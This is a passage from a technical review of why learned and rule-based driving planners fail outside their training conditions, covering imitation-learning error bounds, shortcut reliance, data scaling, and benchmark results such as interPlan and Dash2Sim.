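Neighbouring hybrids differ only in who acts at step t. The learner has driven up to that point in both, and the expert drives afterwards in both. If the learner and the expert choose the same action at step t, the difference is zero. If they disagree, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the whole drive when an expert takes over straight afterwards. Each term is then at most uε, so

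J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

An expert can quickly correct a bad steering command on a wide, empty road, so u is small there. Beside a cliff, u may be as large as T, in which case the second bound is no better than the first.

In a toy example, a planner acts ten times a second for 20 seconds, so T = 200, and makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step. If it cannot recover from a mistake, the expected time off course is the sum of 1 − 0.999ᵗ over the 200 steps, or about 19 steps. Only 18% of drives contain a mistake, but in those drives the planner is off course for about half the time on average. If it recovers in one step, the expected time off course is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2 steps. Over 400 steps, the expected time off course is about 71 steps without recovery and 0.4 with it. An open-loop test would show the same error rate, one in a thousand, for both planners.

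Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to make ε small in the situations the learner itself reaches. The expert drives first, and the engineers train a planner on the recording. Then the planner drives, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the planner reached. The engineers add these answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it and repeat. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T and a planner of the chosen type that can imitate the expert well on the combined data.

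One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With ordinary cloning, more laps from the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were very similar and contained hardly any recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after fifteen rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings did not show how to get unstuck.

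Failures caused by accumulating error depend on how long the planner has been driving. The planner's error is small at each recorded position, but the car drifts farther from the recorded path during a closed-loop run. A tester can confirm the diagnosis by returning the car to the recorded path every few seconds. If the failures disappear, they depended on accumulated error.

### When the length of the drive matters

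Later theory has changed this picture in two directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from recordings alone does not have to produce quadratic growth. They consider cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the learner −log p when it gave probability p to the expert's action. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

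8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded drives, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and R is the range of the total reward for a drive. T does not appear in the bound, but it can affect R. If the reward depends only on arrival, R is 1 and the bound does not change with the length of the drive. If every step adds to the reward, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T.

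The proof bounds the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a drive, rather than at a single step. That chance was 18% in the toy case and rises to 33% for a 400-step drive, because the toy case keeps ε fixed. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, the learner also learns more about each step from longer recordings, and the bound stays the same.

Those assumptions are strong. The learner must be able to represent the expert exactly, which a planner with three cameras and no microphone cannot do if the human driver reacted to a siren. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this harder case. The result also requires all steps to share one set of parameters, as in most modern networks. With a separate policy for each step, |Π| would grow with T, so the result would depend on T again. Human drivers also vary in what they do, and with a variable expert,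 the error falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of T when every step counts.

Steering and acceleration raise a further difficulty, because they are continuous. A learner that steers 0.1371 radians where the expert steered 0.1372 has technically disagreed, and it will disagree at almost every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measure how far apart the actions are. They construct problems in which a learner can imitate closely on the expert's data, with an error of order εₙ after n recordings, but has an expected extra cost in use of at least

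C · min{1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

where C is a constant, and L and M limit how sharply the learned policy may change. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000, so even a tiny error soon reaches the ceiling. This happens although the systems are stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially both with no control and with the expert in control.

The construction uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and there are too few recordings to tell which world is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would not imitate the expert. A learner that imitates well must therefore amplify its own errors in one of the two worlds.

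| Result | Main assumptions | Extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error rate ε on the expert's situations; no guarantee of recovery | Up to T²ε |
| Ross and colleagues | Error rate ε on the learner's own situations; one mistake costs at most u | Up to uTε |
| Foster and colleagues | Logarithmic loss; consistent expert whom the learner can represent; shared parameters | No growth if only the final result counts, linear if every step does |
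| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; smooth policy with no memory and only simple noise | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

The exponential result is for the worst case and does not imply that every car will behave this way. In Foster and colleagues' test on a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the imitator's loss did not grow with the length of the task. Driving is less stable than the constructed systems, however, because a car with its steering wheel held still does not return to its lane. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

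The same study also found ways to limit the growth of errors in stable systems. In simulations, a planner that commits to several actions at a time did better than one that chooses a new action at each step. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise, also reduced error growth. Ordinary cloning is enough if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

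### Shortcuts and the car's own speed

A car travelling at 50 km/h will usually be going about as fast a moment later, so its past motion predicts the expert's next action very well. In 2019 de Haan and colleagues called reliance on such shortcuts causal confusion. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake when it is lit, which matches the recordings but doesn't work on the road. Codevilla and colleagues described a related fault the same year. In their recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary in the next frame, and their learned planner sometimes stopped and did not start again.

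Newer planners have the same weakness. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who found that removing the perception input barely changes the scores on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives often used for open-loop tests. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, lists an average distance from the human trajectory of 0.35 metres for a small network that works from the car's own motion, and 0.66 metres for UniAD, which uses six cameras. The small network also has a lower collision rate on this test, 0.37% against 0.62%.

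These results show that the test rewards a shortcut, but not whether a planner with cameras fails to detect an obstacle or detects it and drives on. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then generates a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. They placed a stationary object 8 to 30 metres ahead in simulated scenes and paired each scene with a copy that lacked only the object. In the scenes with an object, 58.1% of the generated trajectories ran into it. Yet a linear classifier using the model's internal visual features distinguished scenes with the object from those without it with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

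Some of those objects were too close for any planner to avoid. A closed-loop test avoided this problem by placing a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructed street scenes, where stopping needed a gentle deceleration of at most 1.4 m/s². Front collisions rose from about a quarter of runs without the added obstacle to about four fifths with it. In another 24 scenes, a car already in the traffic stopped, and the planner had to brake to avoid it. The planner slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its normal drive but still hit the car in 13 of these scenes.

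Cercola and colleagues then removed one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the record of the car's past motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about twelve times as much in 120 clips of roadworks, crowds and other unusual events. The written reasoning affected the plan even less. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by 0.41 metres, in the wrong direction.

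The twin scenes are better evidence than the ratio of ten, because they change something that should matter and measure how little the plan changes in response. The ratio is harder to interpret. Speed should matter a good deal, since a faster car covers more ground in six seconds, and a model that has always received its past motion may behave oddly when it suddenly gets none.

The planner could brake when the researchers forced the connection. Alpamayo-1.5 builds a trajectory x in small steps, each in a direction v that the network supplies. They added a term to each step:

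xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − η ∇E(xₖ)

E is large for trajectories that run into the obstacle, its gradient ∇E points towards higher values of E, and η sets the strength of the correction. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of trajectories that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5% without retraining. At new sites, the researchers estimated the position from the model's internal features, and the share fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. They leave open how to trigger the correction reliably when the scenes look different.

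A shortcut can cause a failure from the first step, even when the car is exactly on the recorded path, so returning the car to that path does not help. The sign of a shortcut is a plan that hardly changes when a tester adds an obstacle, or changes a great deal when the tester removes a harmless cue, as with the cones and warning signs in Fail2Drive.

### Training that rewards resemblance

Even a planner with no shortcuts learns to do what its training objective measures. In imitation learning, this is usually the distance between the planned and recorded trajectories. Suppose a human driver passes a parked car with half a metre to spare. A plan that passes 0.6 metres further from the car is safe, while one 0.6 metres closer hits it. Both plans are the same distance from the recording, so they receive the same penalty.

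Training a planner to minimise squared error can produce a plan that no human would choose. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right, the single path with the lowest squared error runs through the obstacle's centre. Planners that generate several candidate trajectories avoid this fault, but they may still learn to rank the most typical trajectory above the safest one.

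The objective also weights each situation by how often it occurs in the training data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, used recordings in which 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% turning and 3% lane changes. A tiny improvement in lane keeping can outweigh a serious error in an emergency stop, because the recordings contain so few emergency stops.

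Look's experiments show that a planner's resemblance to recorded driving only weakly predicts how well it drives. He kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with sixteen hand-written ones. One of them had an average error of 1.34 metres on nuScenes, compared with 0.95 for UniAD's own planner. But in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, it scored 35.7 out of 100, while UniAD's planner scored 32.0. The hand-written planner with the smallest nuScenes error, 0.74 metres, scored 34.9 in HUGSIM, well below the best score of 41.8. Seven of the sixteen scored below UniAD's planner, so replacing a learned planner with rules does not guarantee improvement.

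A tester can check for this mechanism by ranking several planners or training checkpoints by how closely they match the recordings, then ranking them again by collisions and progress. If the rankings disagree, it can mean that the training objective favours the wrong planner. A shortcut can cause the same disagreement, so the tester should first rule that out by changing the cues one at a time.

### Answers where there are no data

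Training constrains a network's output near the training examples. Elsewhere, the network still returns a trajectory, but that trajectory depends on the network's structure and on chance.

Good results inside the training data are weak evidence of how a learned planner will perform outside it, as an invented example shows. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in v²/8 metres, where v is its speed in metres per second. That is 3.9 metres from 20 km/h and 24.1 metres from 50 km/h. A learner that draws a straight line between these two points is off by at most about 2.2 metres in that range. At 100 km/h, the line gives 58 metres, but the car needs 96. An error bar based on speeds between 20 and 50 km/h would still be about two metres.

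Driving recordings have such gaps where safety matters, because good drivers avoid dangerous situations. Cercola and colleagues searched recorded drives for moments when a moving car had a stationary object ahead in its corridor. They found 273, but most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none of the situations required the car to brake. Only 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's plans in these situations hit the object, so a developer with only those recordings would have seen almost nothing wrong.

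Extrapolation shows up as a sharp rise in error beyond some limit in the data, without a matching drop in the planner's reported confidence. A tester can find the limit by varying one condition in steps, as in the sweep with narrowing gaps. Separately trained networks often disagree in such regions, and some monitors use this disagreement to detect them. A planner that searches for the best trajectory according to a learned model can make matters worse, since the search may choose a trajectory that scores well only because the model is wrong about it.

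### Repairing the training

Engineers can perturb the training data so that it covers the region around the expert's path. They shift the recorded car sideways or change its heading, then add a trajectory that leads back. This directly targets accumulating error, and Simchowitz and colleagues' result on widely spread recordings explains why it can work. Look lists the need for such perturbations among the known weaknesses of behaviour cloning. But the method covers only the kinds of error that engineers thought to add, and it did not protect the imitation planners in *Shift & Drift* from large losses under noise.

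Engineers can try to prevent the motion shortcut by withholding the input it depends on. ChauffeurNet, a 2018 driving model, randomly dropped the car's past motion during training, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) builds a planner with two branches, one of which reaches its decision after encoding the scene without the car's own motion. The paper reports less reliance on the shortcut and good results on nuScenes, but good open-loop scores there are weak evidence that the fix works, since a planner can also get them by using the shortcut. Naumann and colleagues left out past motion to keep their planner from using the shortcut, but they still gave it the current speed and acceleration, which may be enough for a shortcut.

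Other methods deal with changes in how the scene looks. Paudel distinguishes domain randomisation, which trains on a wide range of environments, from domain adaptation, which adds data from the place where the robot will work. Designers who use randomisation don't need that data but must guess which variations will matter, while those who use adaptation must know in advance where the robot will work.

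Expert correction, as in DAgger, supplies examples of recovery that ordinary recordings lack. It is awkward with a human expert, who must judge the right steering angle for a car they are not driving, after a half-trained planner has driven it into trouble. Ross and colleagues let the expert make some of the decisions in early rounds, which keeps the learner out of situations it will not meet once it improves. In a simulator, a program with access to the true positions of all objects can act as the expert. Either way, the method collects mistakes only where the learner drives, so it will not teach a planner about hay bales if there are none on the training roads.

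Reinforcement learning in simulation changes the objective as well as the data. The planner experiences the results of its own errors, and the reward can penalise a collision regardless of what a human did. RAD, described in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, trains a planner this way in street scenes reconstructed from recordings. CaRL's results in *Shift & Drift* are the best evidence for this approach so far, despite the doubts about its reward. However, the planner may learn to exploit unrealistic traffic in the simulator, and it gets no experience of situations the simulator lacks.

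### Whether more data will close the gap

Scaling studies train similar models on more and more data and fit a curve to the results. The usual form is a power law,

L = βxᶜ

where L is the error, x is the amount of data, β is a constant and c is a negative number. Naumann and colleagues trained planners on ten datasets, each twice the size of the one before, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The full set covers over 400,000 km in more than ten countries, and the training and test drives come from separate areas. According to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), the study found roughly log-linear gains in both open-loop and closed-loop measures, so that each doubling brought about the same improvement. Larger models gained faster once they had a lot of data.

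More than one such curve supports the case for scale. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) turned prediction models of different sizes into planners and counted their failures in closed-loop simulation. It concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, contrary to earlier work on imitation. If this is right, developers can improve open-loop performance, which is easier to measure, and expect safer driving. *DriveVLA-W0* also cites work on robots in which a greater variety of places and objects steadily improved performance, including in places the robots had not seen before.

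There are good theoretical reasons to expect this. A big enough fleet records many drivers who swerve, brake late or drift and recover, so its data also cover positions away from the ordinary path. It also records more examples of each rare situation, so one that is outside the design conditions of a planner with 100 hours of data may be routine for a planner with a million. Networks may also learn something general from one obstacle that helps with the next. Developers can get more from each hour of data, too. *DriveVLA-W0* trains its planner to predict how the scene will develop as well as how to drive, which gives the network far more to learn from than a few points on a trajectory. On this view, the failures in current benchmarks result from small datasets, and new architectures or hand-written safeguards will soon be a waste of effort.

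Planners may not improve as fast in rare cases as in common ones. Naumann and colleagues fitted separate curves for lane keeping, turning and lane changes, and found that scaling differs between manoeuvres. But even lane changing, the least common of these, makes up 3% of the data, or about 250 hours in the largest dataset. An event that happens once in 1,000 hours would appear about eight times in that whole dataset. The curves therefore provide little evidence of how planners improve at handling blocked roads or animals in the lane.

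In a simple model, the error on each type of situation follows the same power law in its own number of examples, with exponent c = −0.3, and nothing learned about one type helps with another. Doubling all the data then cuts the error on every type by 19%, so a situation a thousand times rarer than another keeps an error about eight times as high, however large the dataset grows. If engineers instead collect a hundred times as many examples of the rare situation, its error falls by a factor of four, and the dataset grows by only about a tenth. Adding the same amount of data at random would cut the error by about 3%. This fits a result that *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes to Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. Any learning that carries over between situations would lower the error on rare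 ones further, and the main dispute is over how much carries over.

Other parts of the gap may not shrink with more recordings of the same kind. The kart did not improve with extra expert laps. Past motion predicts the next action just as well in a million hours of driving as in a thousand, so a larger dataset does not train the network to stop relying on it. Alpamayo-1.5, a recent model from a company with a great deal of driving data, still showed this weakness. Adding recordings also does not change the training objective.

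The closed-loop evidence for scale has a related problem. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* counts a run as a failure if the planner causes a collision, gets significantly further than the human driver did, or gets significantly less far. Two of these three criteria measure resemblance to the recording, as open-loop scores do, which alone would make the two kinds of score agree more closely. The newer planners on Fail2Drive had higher scores but much the same relative drop. Those planners differ in many ways besides their data, so this doesn't refute the case for scale. A direct test would be to train one planner on increasing amounts of data and plot its matched generalisation gap at each size, once with randomly chosen recordings and once with added rare cases.

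## Why hand-written planners and controllers fail when their assumptions break

A hand-written planner can fail on a new road even though it isn't trained on data, because its programmers' assumptions, its tuned parameters or its list of permitted manoeuvres may be wrong there.

### A rule for following the car ahead

Many hand-written planners use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published it in 2000 to simulate jams on German motorways. It sets the car's acceleration to

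dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s* consists of a standing distance s₀, a time headway T and an allowance for closing speed. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up towards v₀. When the gap is smaller than s*, the last term makes the car brake.

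A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed brakes at about b_k²/b, where b_k = v²/(2s) is the steady deceleration that would just stop it in time. Take b = 2 m/s² and a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). At 80 metres from the obstacle, b_k is 1.4 m/s² and the car brakes at 1.0 m/s², which is less than b_k. At 40 metres, b_k is 2.8 m/s² and the car brakes at 4.0 m/s², which is more than b_k and brings the approach back under control. Treiber and colleagues therefore call the model collision-free.

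That property holds as long as the car can brake as hard as the formula requires. From 20 metres, that is 15.8 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver on dry tarmac. The car would still stop in time on dry tarmac, because 5.6 m/s² is enough, but it would not on a slippery road.

### A dry-road stop on snow

The shortest distance in which a car can stop is

d = v²/(2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road. Assume, for illustration, that μ is 0.8 on dry tarmac and 0.2 on packed snow. From 15 m/s, the car needs 14 metres on tarmac and 57 metres on snow, before counting any reaction time.

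Suppose the car comes round a bend on snow and finds a lorry standing 40 metres ahead. A controller that assumes a dry road plans a smooth stop at 2.8 m/s², well below its assumed limit of 7.8 m/s², but on snow the car can brake at only 2.0 m/s². The controller detects that the car is slowing too little and commands more braking, but the tyres have no more grip. The car hits the lorry at about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h.

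Once the lorry is visible, no change to the braking can prevent the collision. To stop within 40 metres on snow, the car must enter the bend at no more than 12.5 m/s, so the planner needed the right μ before it saw the lorry. Setting μ to 0.2 everywhere would be safe, but the car would take dry bends needlessly slowly. Estimating μ while driving would let the car slow down only where grip is low, but it adds a component that can also be wrong.

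### Numbers that suit one place

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used IDM to drive the test car in nuPlan. It scored 77 in reactive simulation with a maximum acceleration of 1.0 m/s², but 54 with 0.1 m/s². They also found that no single target speed suited all scenarios, because the car either drove aggressively or made too little progress.

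A tuned system can fail when it moves to a new place, as happened in the BARN Challenge, a contest in which teams program the same small wheeled robot to cross dense fields of obstacles. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the final in Philadelphia, where the three best teams in simulation faced courses the organisers had built from about 200 cardboard boxes. None of the three systems could finish a single run without a collision.

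The organisers then gave each team 30 minutes to tune before each of three courses. After tuning, the University of Texas team completed 8 of its 9 counted runs, Virginia completed 4 and Temple completed 2. Temple had won the simulation round with a score of 0.2415 out of 0.25.

Half an hour is too short to write a new planner, so the settings probably caused much of the trouble. But the Texas team also fixed bugs during the contest, and it found that good estimates of the robot's own motion, which are harder to get on a real floor, were crucial in tight spaces. The teams also retuned for every course, so the results don't show whether one set of parameters would have worked on all three. The report on the next year's contest, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023), noted progress towards systems that work without such tuning, although many teams still failed in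 extreme clutter or at higher speeds.

### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

Dauner and colleagues dealt with the target-speed problem by trying several speeds at once. Their planner, PDM-Closed, is the hand-written one in the *Shift & Drift* results. It works as follows:

1. At the start of the drive, it searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centreline.
2. It predicts that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction for eight seconds.
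3. It applies IDM along the centreline with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three sideways positions: on the centreline, one metre to the left and one metre to the right. This produces 15 proposals, each four seconds long.
4. It simulates how the car would follow each proposal.
5. It scores the simulated drives for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.
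6. It picks the best one, but brakes hard instead if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

The two-second limit in step 6 is another tuned number. At 15 m/s it corresponds to 30 metres, which is more than enough on dry tarmac but only about half the distance needed on snow.

PDM-Closed scored 92 in nuPlan's reactive simulation, compared with 77 for plain IDM and 72 for the best learned planner in the study. Its score fell to 89 without the sideways positions, 88 without the different speeds, and 86 without the prediction of other road users. Dauner and colleagues concluded that rule-based planning generalises, but acknowledged they had not specifically tested it in unseen towns or new types of scenario.

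The planner also closely fits this simulator. Step 4 uses the simulator's own vehicle model and controller settings, and the scoring in step 5 closely resembles nuPlan's metrics. In reactive simulation, the surrounding cars follow IDM too. nuPlan's developers warned in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that this may favour a planner built on the same formula. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested this by replacing the IDM traffic with cars driven by a learned model. On a set of hard scenarios, the IDM planner's score fell from 62.3 to 57.5, while that of GC-PGP, a learned planner, rose from 42.8 to 46.1, so IDM's lead shrank from 19.5 points to 11.4.

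There is also a bias in the other direction. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some of nuPlan's rules in effect reward resemblance to the recorded drive, which lowers the score of any planner that doesn't imitate it.

### Eighty altered scenarios

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes but still scores 92 on nuPlan, which shows how rarely nuPlan requires a lane change. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 altered nuPlan scenarios (*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, 2024). In 50 scenarios, they added parked vehicles, roadworks, crashed cars, or pedestrians who step out as the car approaches. In the other 30, they moved the destination so that the car must change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle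 scores zero for that scenario. None of the planners had trained on the altered scenarios.

| Planner | Method | nuPlan | interPlan | Change | Reached goal lane (%) | No collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | −54% | 0 | 100 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 | −60% | 0 | 100 |
| IDM with MOBIL | Rules, with lane changes | 75 | 31 | −59% | 52 | 80 |
| DTPP | Learned scoring of sampled paths | 73 | 25 | −66% | 33 | 93 |
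| PDM-Open | Imitation | 54 | 25 | −54% | 40 | 43 |
| GameFormer | Imitation | 75 | 11 | −85% | 30 | 87 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 55 | 10 | −82% | 17 | 67 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 50 | 4 | −92% | 30 | 47 |

The last two columns cover only the lane-change scenarios. PDM-Closed never reached the goal lane in these, yet it scored 62 because it drove smoothly and safely in the wrong lane. Those 30 scenarios contribute 23 points to its overall score of 42. It scored 74 at edging past parked cars, where a one-metre sideways shift was often enough. Where the car had to move further over, it scored 18 at roadworks, 9 when overtaking a parked vehicle and 0 at accident sites.

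The rule-based planners scored highest, partly because their failures lost them fewer points. The learned planners could leave the lane, and most of them reached the goal lane in about a third of the scenarios, but they lost more points for collisions and driving off the road. As on Fail2Drive's blocked roads, part of each drop in score may come from added difficulty.

### Adding the missing manoeuvres

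*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends PDM-Closed to remove these limits. Its planner, RAD, searches for possible routes at every step, whereas PDM-Closed searches only once. RAD also makes proposals along neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic. It rewards getting closer to the destination, and when it detects a blockage it reduces the penalties for leaving the lane or driving against the permitted direction. It also adds a library of manoeuvres, such as swerves, taken from recorded human driving.

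RAD scored 72 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. Its score on ordinary nuPlan scenarios hardly changed, at 92.3 against 92.1, so the new manoeuvres did not worsen everyday driving. Scores on interPlan from different papers may not be directly comparable, because *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses 335 scenarios, while the PDM-Closed score that Ghosh and colleagues list comes from the original 80.

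In their view, many scenarios that researchers call hard are hard only for a planner that cannot change lanes. The evidence supports this for interPlan, so PDM-Closed's score of 42 does not measure what rule-based planners can do. By the same reasoning, RAD's 72 is limited evidence that it generalises. InterPlan had been public for two years when RAD appeared, and RAD's additions closely match its scenarios. RAD's programmers, like those of the expert in Fail2Drive, knew which scenarios to expect. A fair test of RAD's generalisation would use obstacles that its programmers had not seen when they wrote the code.

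RAD is also not purely hand-written, because its library comes from recordings. On a separate set of interPlan scenarios, the credit for approaching the destination raised its score from 84.3 to 90.2, and relaxing the penalties raised it to 93.0. Those tests started from a version that already had the library and the extra lanes, so they don't measure how much either contributed.

### Work zones filmed from the dashboard

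Some of the same researchers then tested planners in real work zones. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed traffic scenes from dashcam videos and matched them to public maps. They kept 2,201 scenes, from 17 American cities, that scored above 90 when the original drive was replayed. All the planners had been trained on ordinary nuPlan driving.

| Planner | Method | Score | Collisions (%) | Left permitted lanes (%) | Score, reactive |
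|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | 17.7 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 24.0 | 51.8 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| PLUTO without its rules | Imitation | 32.7 | 10.5 | 23.4 | 40.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2 | 27.3 | 53.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then rules | 57.5 | 4.7 | 17.8 | 59.7 |

In non-reactive simulation, PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points. Its lead over the best of them fell to 13 points when the traffic reacted. PDM-Closed had few collisions but made slow progress, and it left the lanes that the human driver had used in 27% of the scenes, or 9% when every mapped lane counted as drivable. PDM-Closed keeps following the normal centreline even though cones and barriers often direct traffic away from it. Removing all moving traffic raised its score by only 3.4 points, so the layout of the work zone was the main difficulty.

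Training on work-zone scenes from all 17 cities improved PlanTF, but it only roughly matched Diffusion Planner, which had not been trained on work zones, and remained far behind PDM-Closed.

The selection of scenes may favour rule-based planners. Some work zones require human drivers to brake hard or cross into an oncoming lane, which scores badly on nuPlan's metrics even when the reconstruction is perfect. The threshold of 90 probably removed many of these scenes, where a planner that cannot change lanes would do worst. The reconstructions also lack traffic lights, and, as in other nuPlan tests, the planners don't have to recognise cones.

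### Standing still and driving on

Hand-written planners tend to stall, because they stop when none of their listed manoeuvres passes the checks. PDM-Closed, for example, stopped in front of the crashed cars in interPlan. Planners trained by imitation tend to keep driving when they shouldn't, because the recordings they learn from mostly show moving cars. The Diffusion Planner collided in more than half of the work zones.

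In one interPlan scenario, PDM-Closed swerved past pedestrians at high speed when it should have waited for them. It scored 48 in the pedestrian scenarios, while plain IDM scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute the lower score to PDM-Closed checking its speed choices only two seconds ahead, which was too late to avoid a collision in two scenarios. IDM with MOBIL, a rule for deciding when a lane change is safe, collided in a fifth of the lane-change scenarios. Some of these collisions happened because the planner relies on vehicles approaching from behind to brake, and others because the controller made the car swing from side to side while merging.

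Among the learned planners, GC-PGP often stopped during lane changes and stayed there. PlanTF barely advanced in the work zones, which largely explains its low collision rate.

How a hand-written planner fails depends more on which assumption broke than on the fact that people wrote the code. If the planner lacks the manoeuvre it needs, the car usually stays stopped. If its model of the road or of other drivers is wrong, an unsafe plan can pass every check and the car carries it out, as on the snowy bend. An engineer can often tell which happened by checking the planner's records for a safe way round among the proposed plans. If there was one, the scoring rejected it; otherwise, the planner's list of manoeuvres was too short.

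### Rules and networks together

When a network proposes trajectories and hand-written rules screen them, the hybrid can use manoeuvres that nobody listed. PLUTO, one such hybrid, ran in the work zones with and without its rules. The rules raised its score from 32.7 to 57.5 and cut its collision rate from 10.5% to 4.7%.

Hallgarten and colleagues instead had a language model choose a behaviour once a second, such as "merge left" or "overtake", and used PDM-Closed to plan the trajectory. Their best version scored 53 on interPlan, 11 points more than PDM-Closed alone. Language models that generated the trajectory directly scored between 16 and 22. The hybrid still got stuck at times because it kept switching between overtaking and waiting.

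A hybrid's gain depends on what each part decides. Dauner and colleagues built one in which a network adjusts PDM-Closed's trajectory only beyond the first two seconds. It drove exactly as well as PDM-Closed because the controller uses only those first two seconds. When they let the network adjust the whole trajectory, the score fell from 92 to 58. RAD-LAD, which adds proposals from a language-based planner to RAD, scored 74 on interPlan, compared with 72 for RAD alone and 40 for the language-based planner alone. Hybrids do not always beat rule-based planners. PLUTO did much worse than PDM-Closed in the five cities of *Shift & Drift*.

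A hybrid planner also inherits the assumptions in its scorer. If the scorer rejects every path across a solid line, the car would still stop at the lane closed by cones, even if the network proposed following the van.

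## How errors pass between modules and how to find the faulty one

On a real road, a planner receives only the outputs of perception and prediction, not the true positions that nuPlan provides. A chain of modules can therefore fail even if each does well in its own test. One module may discard information that the next one needs, or the next may rely on cleaner inputs than it gets. A planner that compares many plans can also favour plans that look good because of errors.

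### Information lost between modules

Modules pass results on in a fixed format, and any information that does not fit the format is lost. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) uses the nuScenes recordings, whose labels cover ten classes of object, including cars, trucks, pedestrians and road barriers. A detector trained only on these labels has no correct class for a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. If it returns "pedestrian", the prediction module may forecast that the sofa will move out of the lane. If it returns nothing, the planner treats the lane as free. The laser readings show a solid object in both cases, but that information is lost because the format requires every object to have a class.

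The planner can also lose information by keeping only the most likely of the futures that the prediction module returns for each vehicle. If a van has a 55% chance of staying in its lane and a 45% chance of pulling out, the planner acts as if it will certainly stay. If the chances shift to 48% and 52% a moment later, the planner acts as if the van will certainly pull out, and the car brakes hard even though the van has barely moved.

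*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) combined several predictors with two planners in nuPlan. One planner considers only the most likely future. The other makes separate plans for different futures but keeps the first moments of the plans identical, so the car can delay choosing between them. In each of the 50 test scenarios, the car and another road user would reach the same spot at nearly the same time. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the forecast error is the average distance between what happened and the best of six forecasts.

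| Predictor | Forecast error (m) | One future: collisions (%) | Score | Several futures: collisions (%) | Score |
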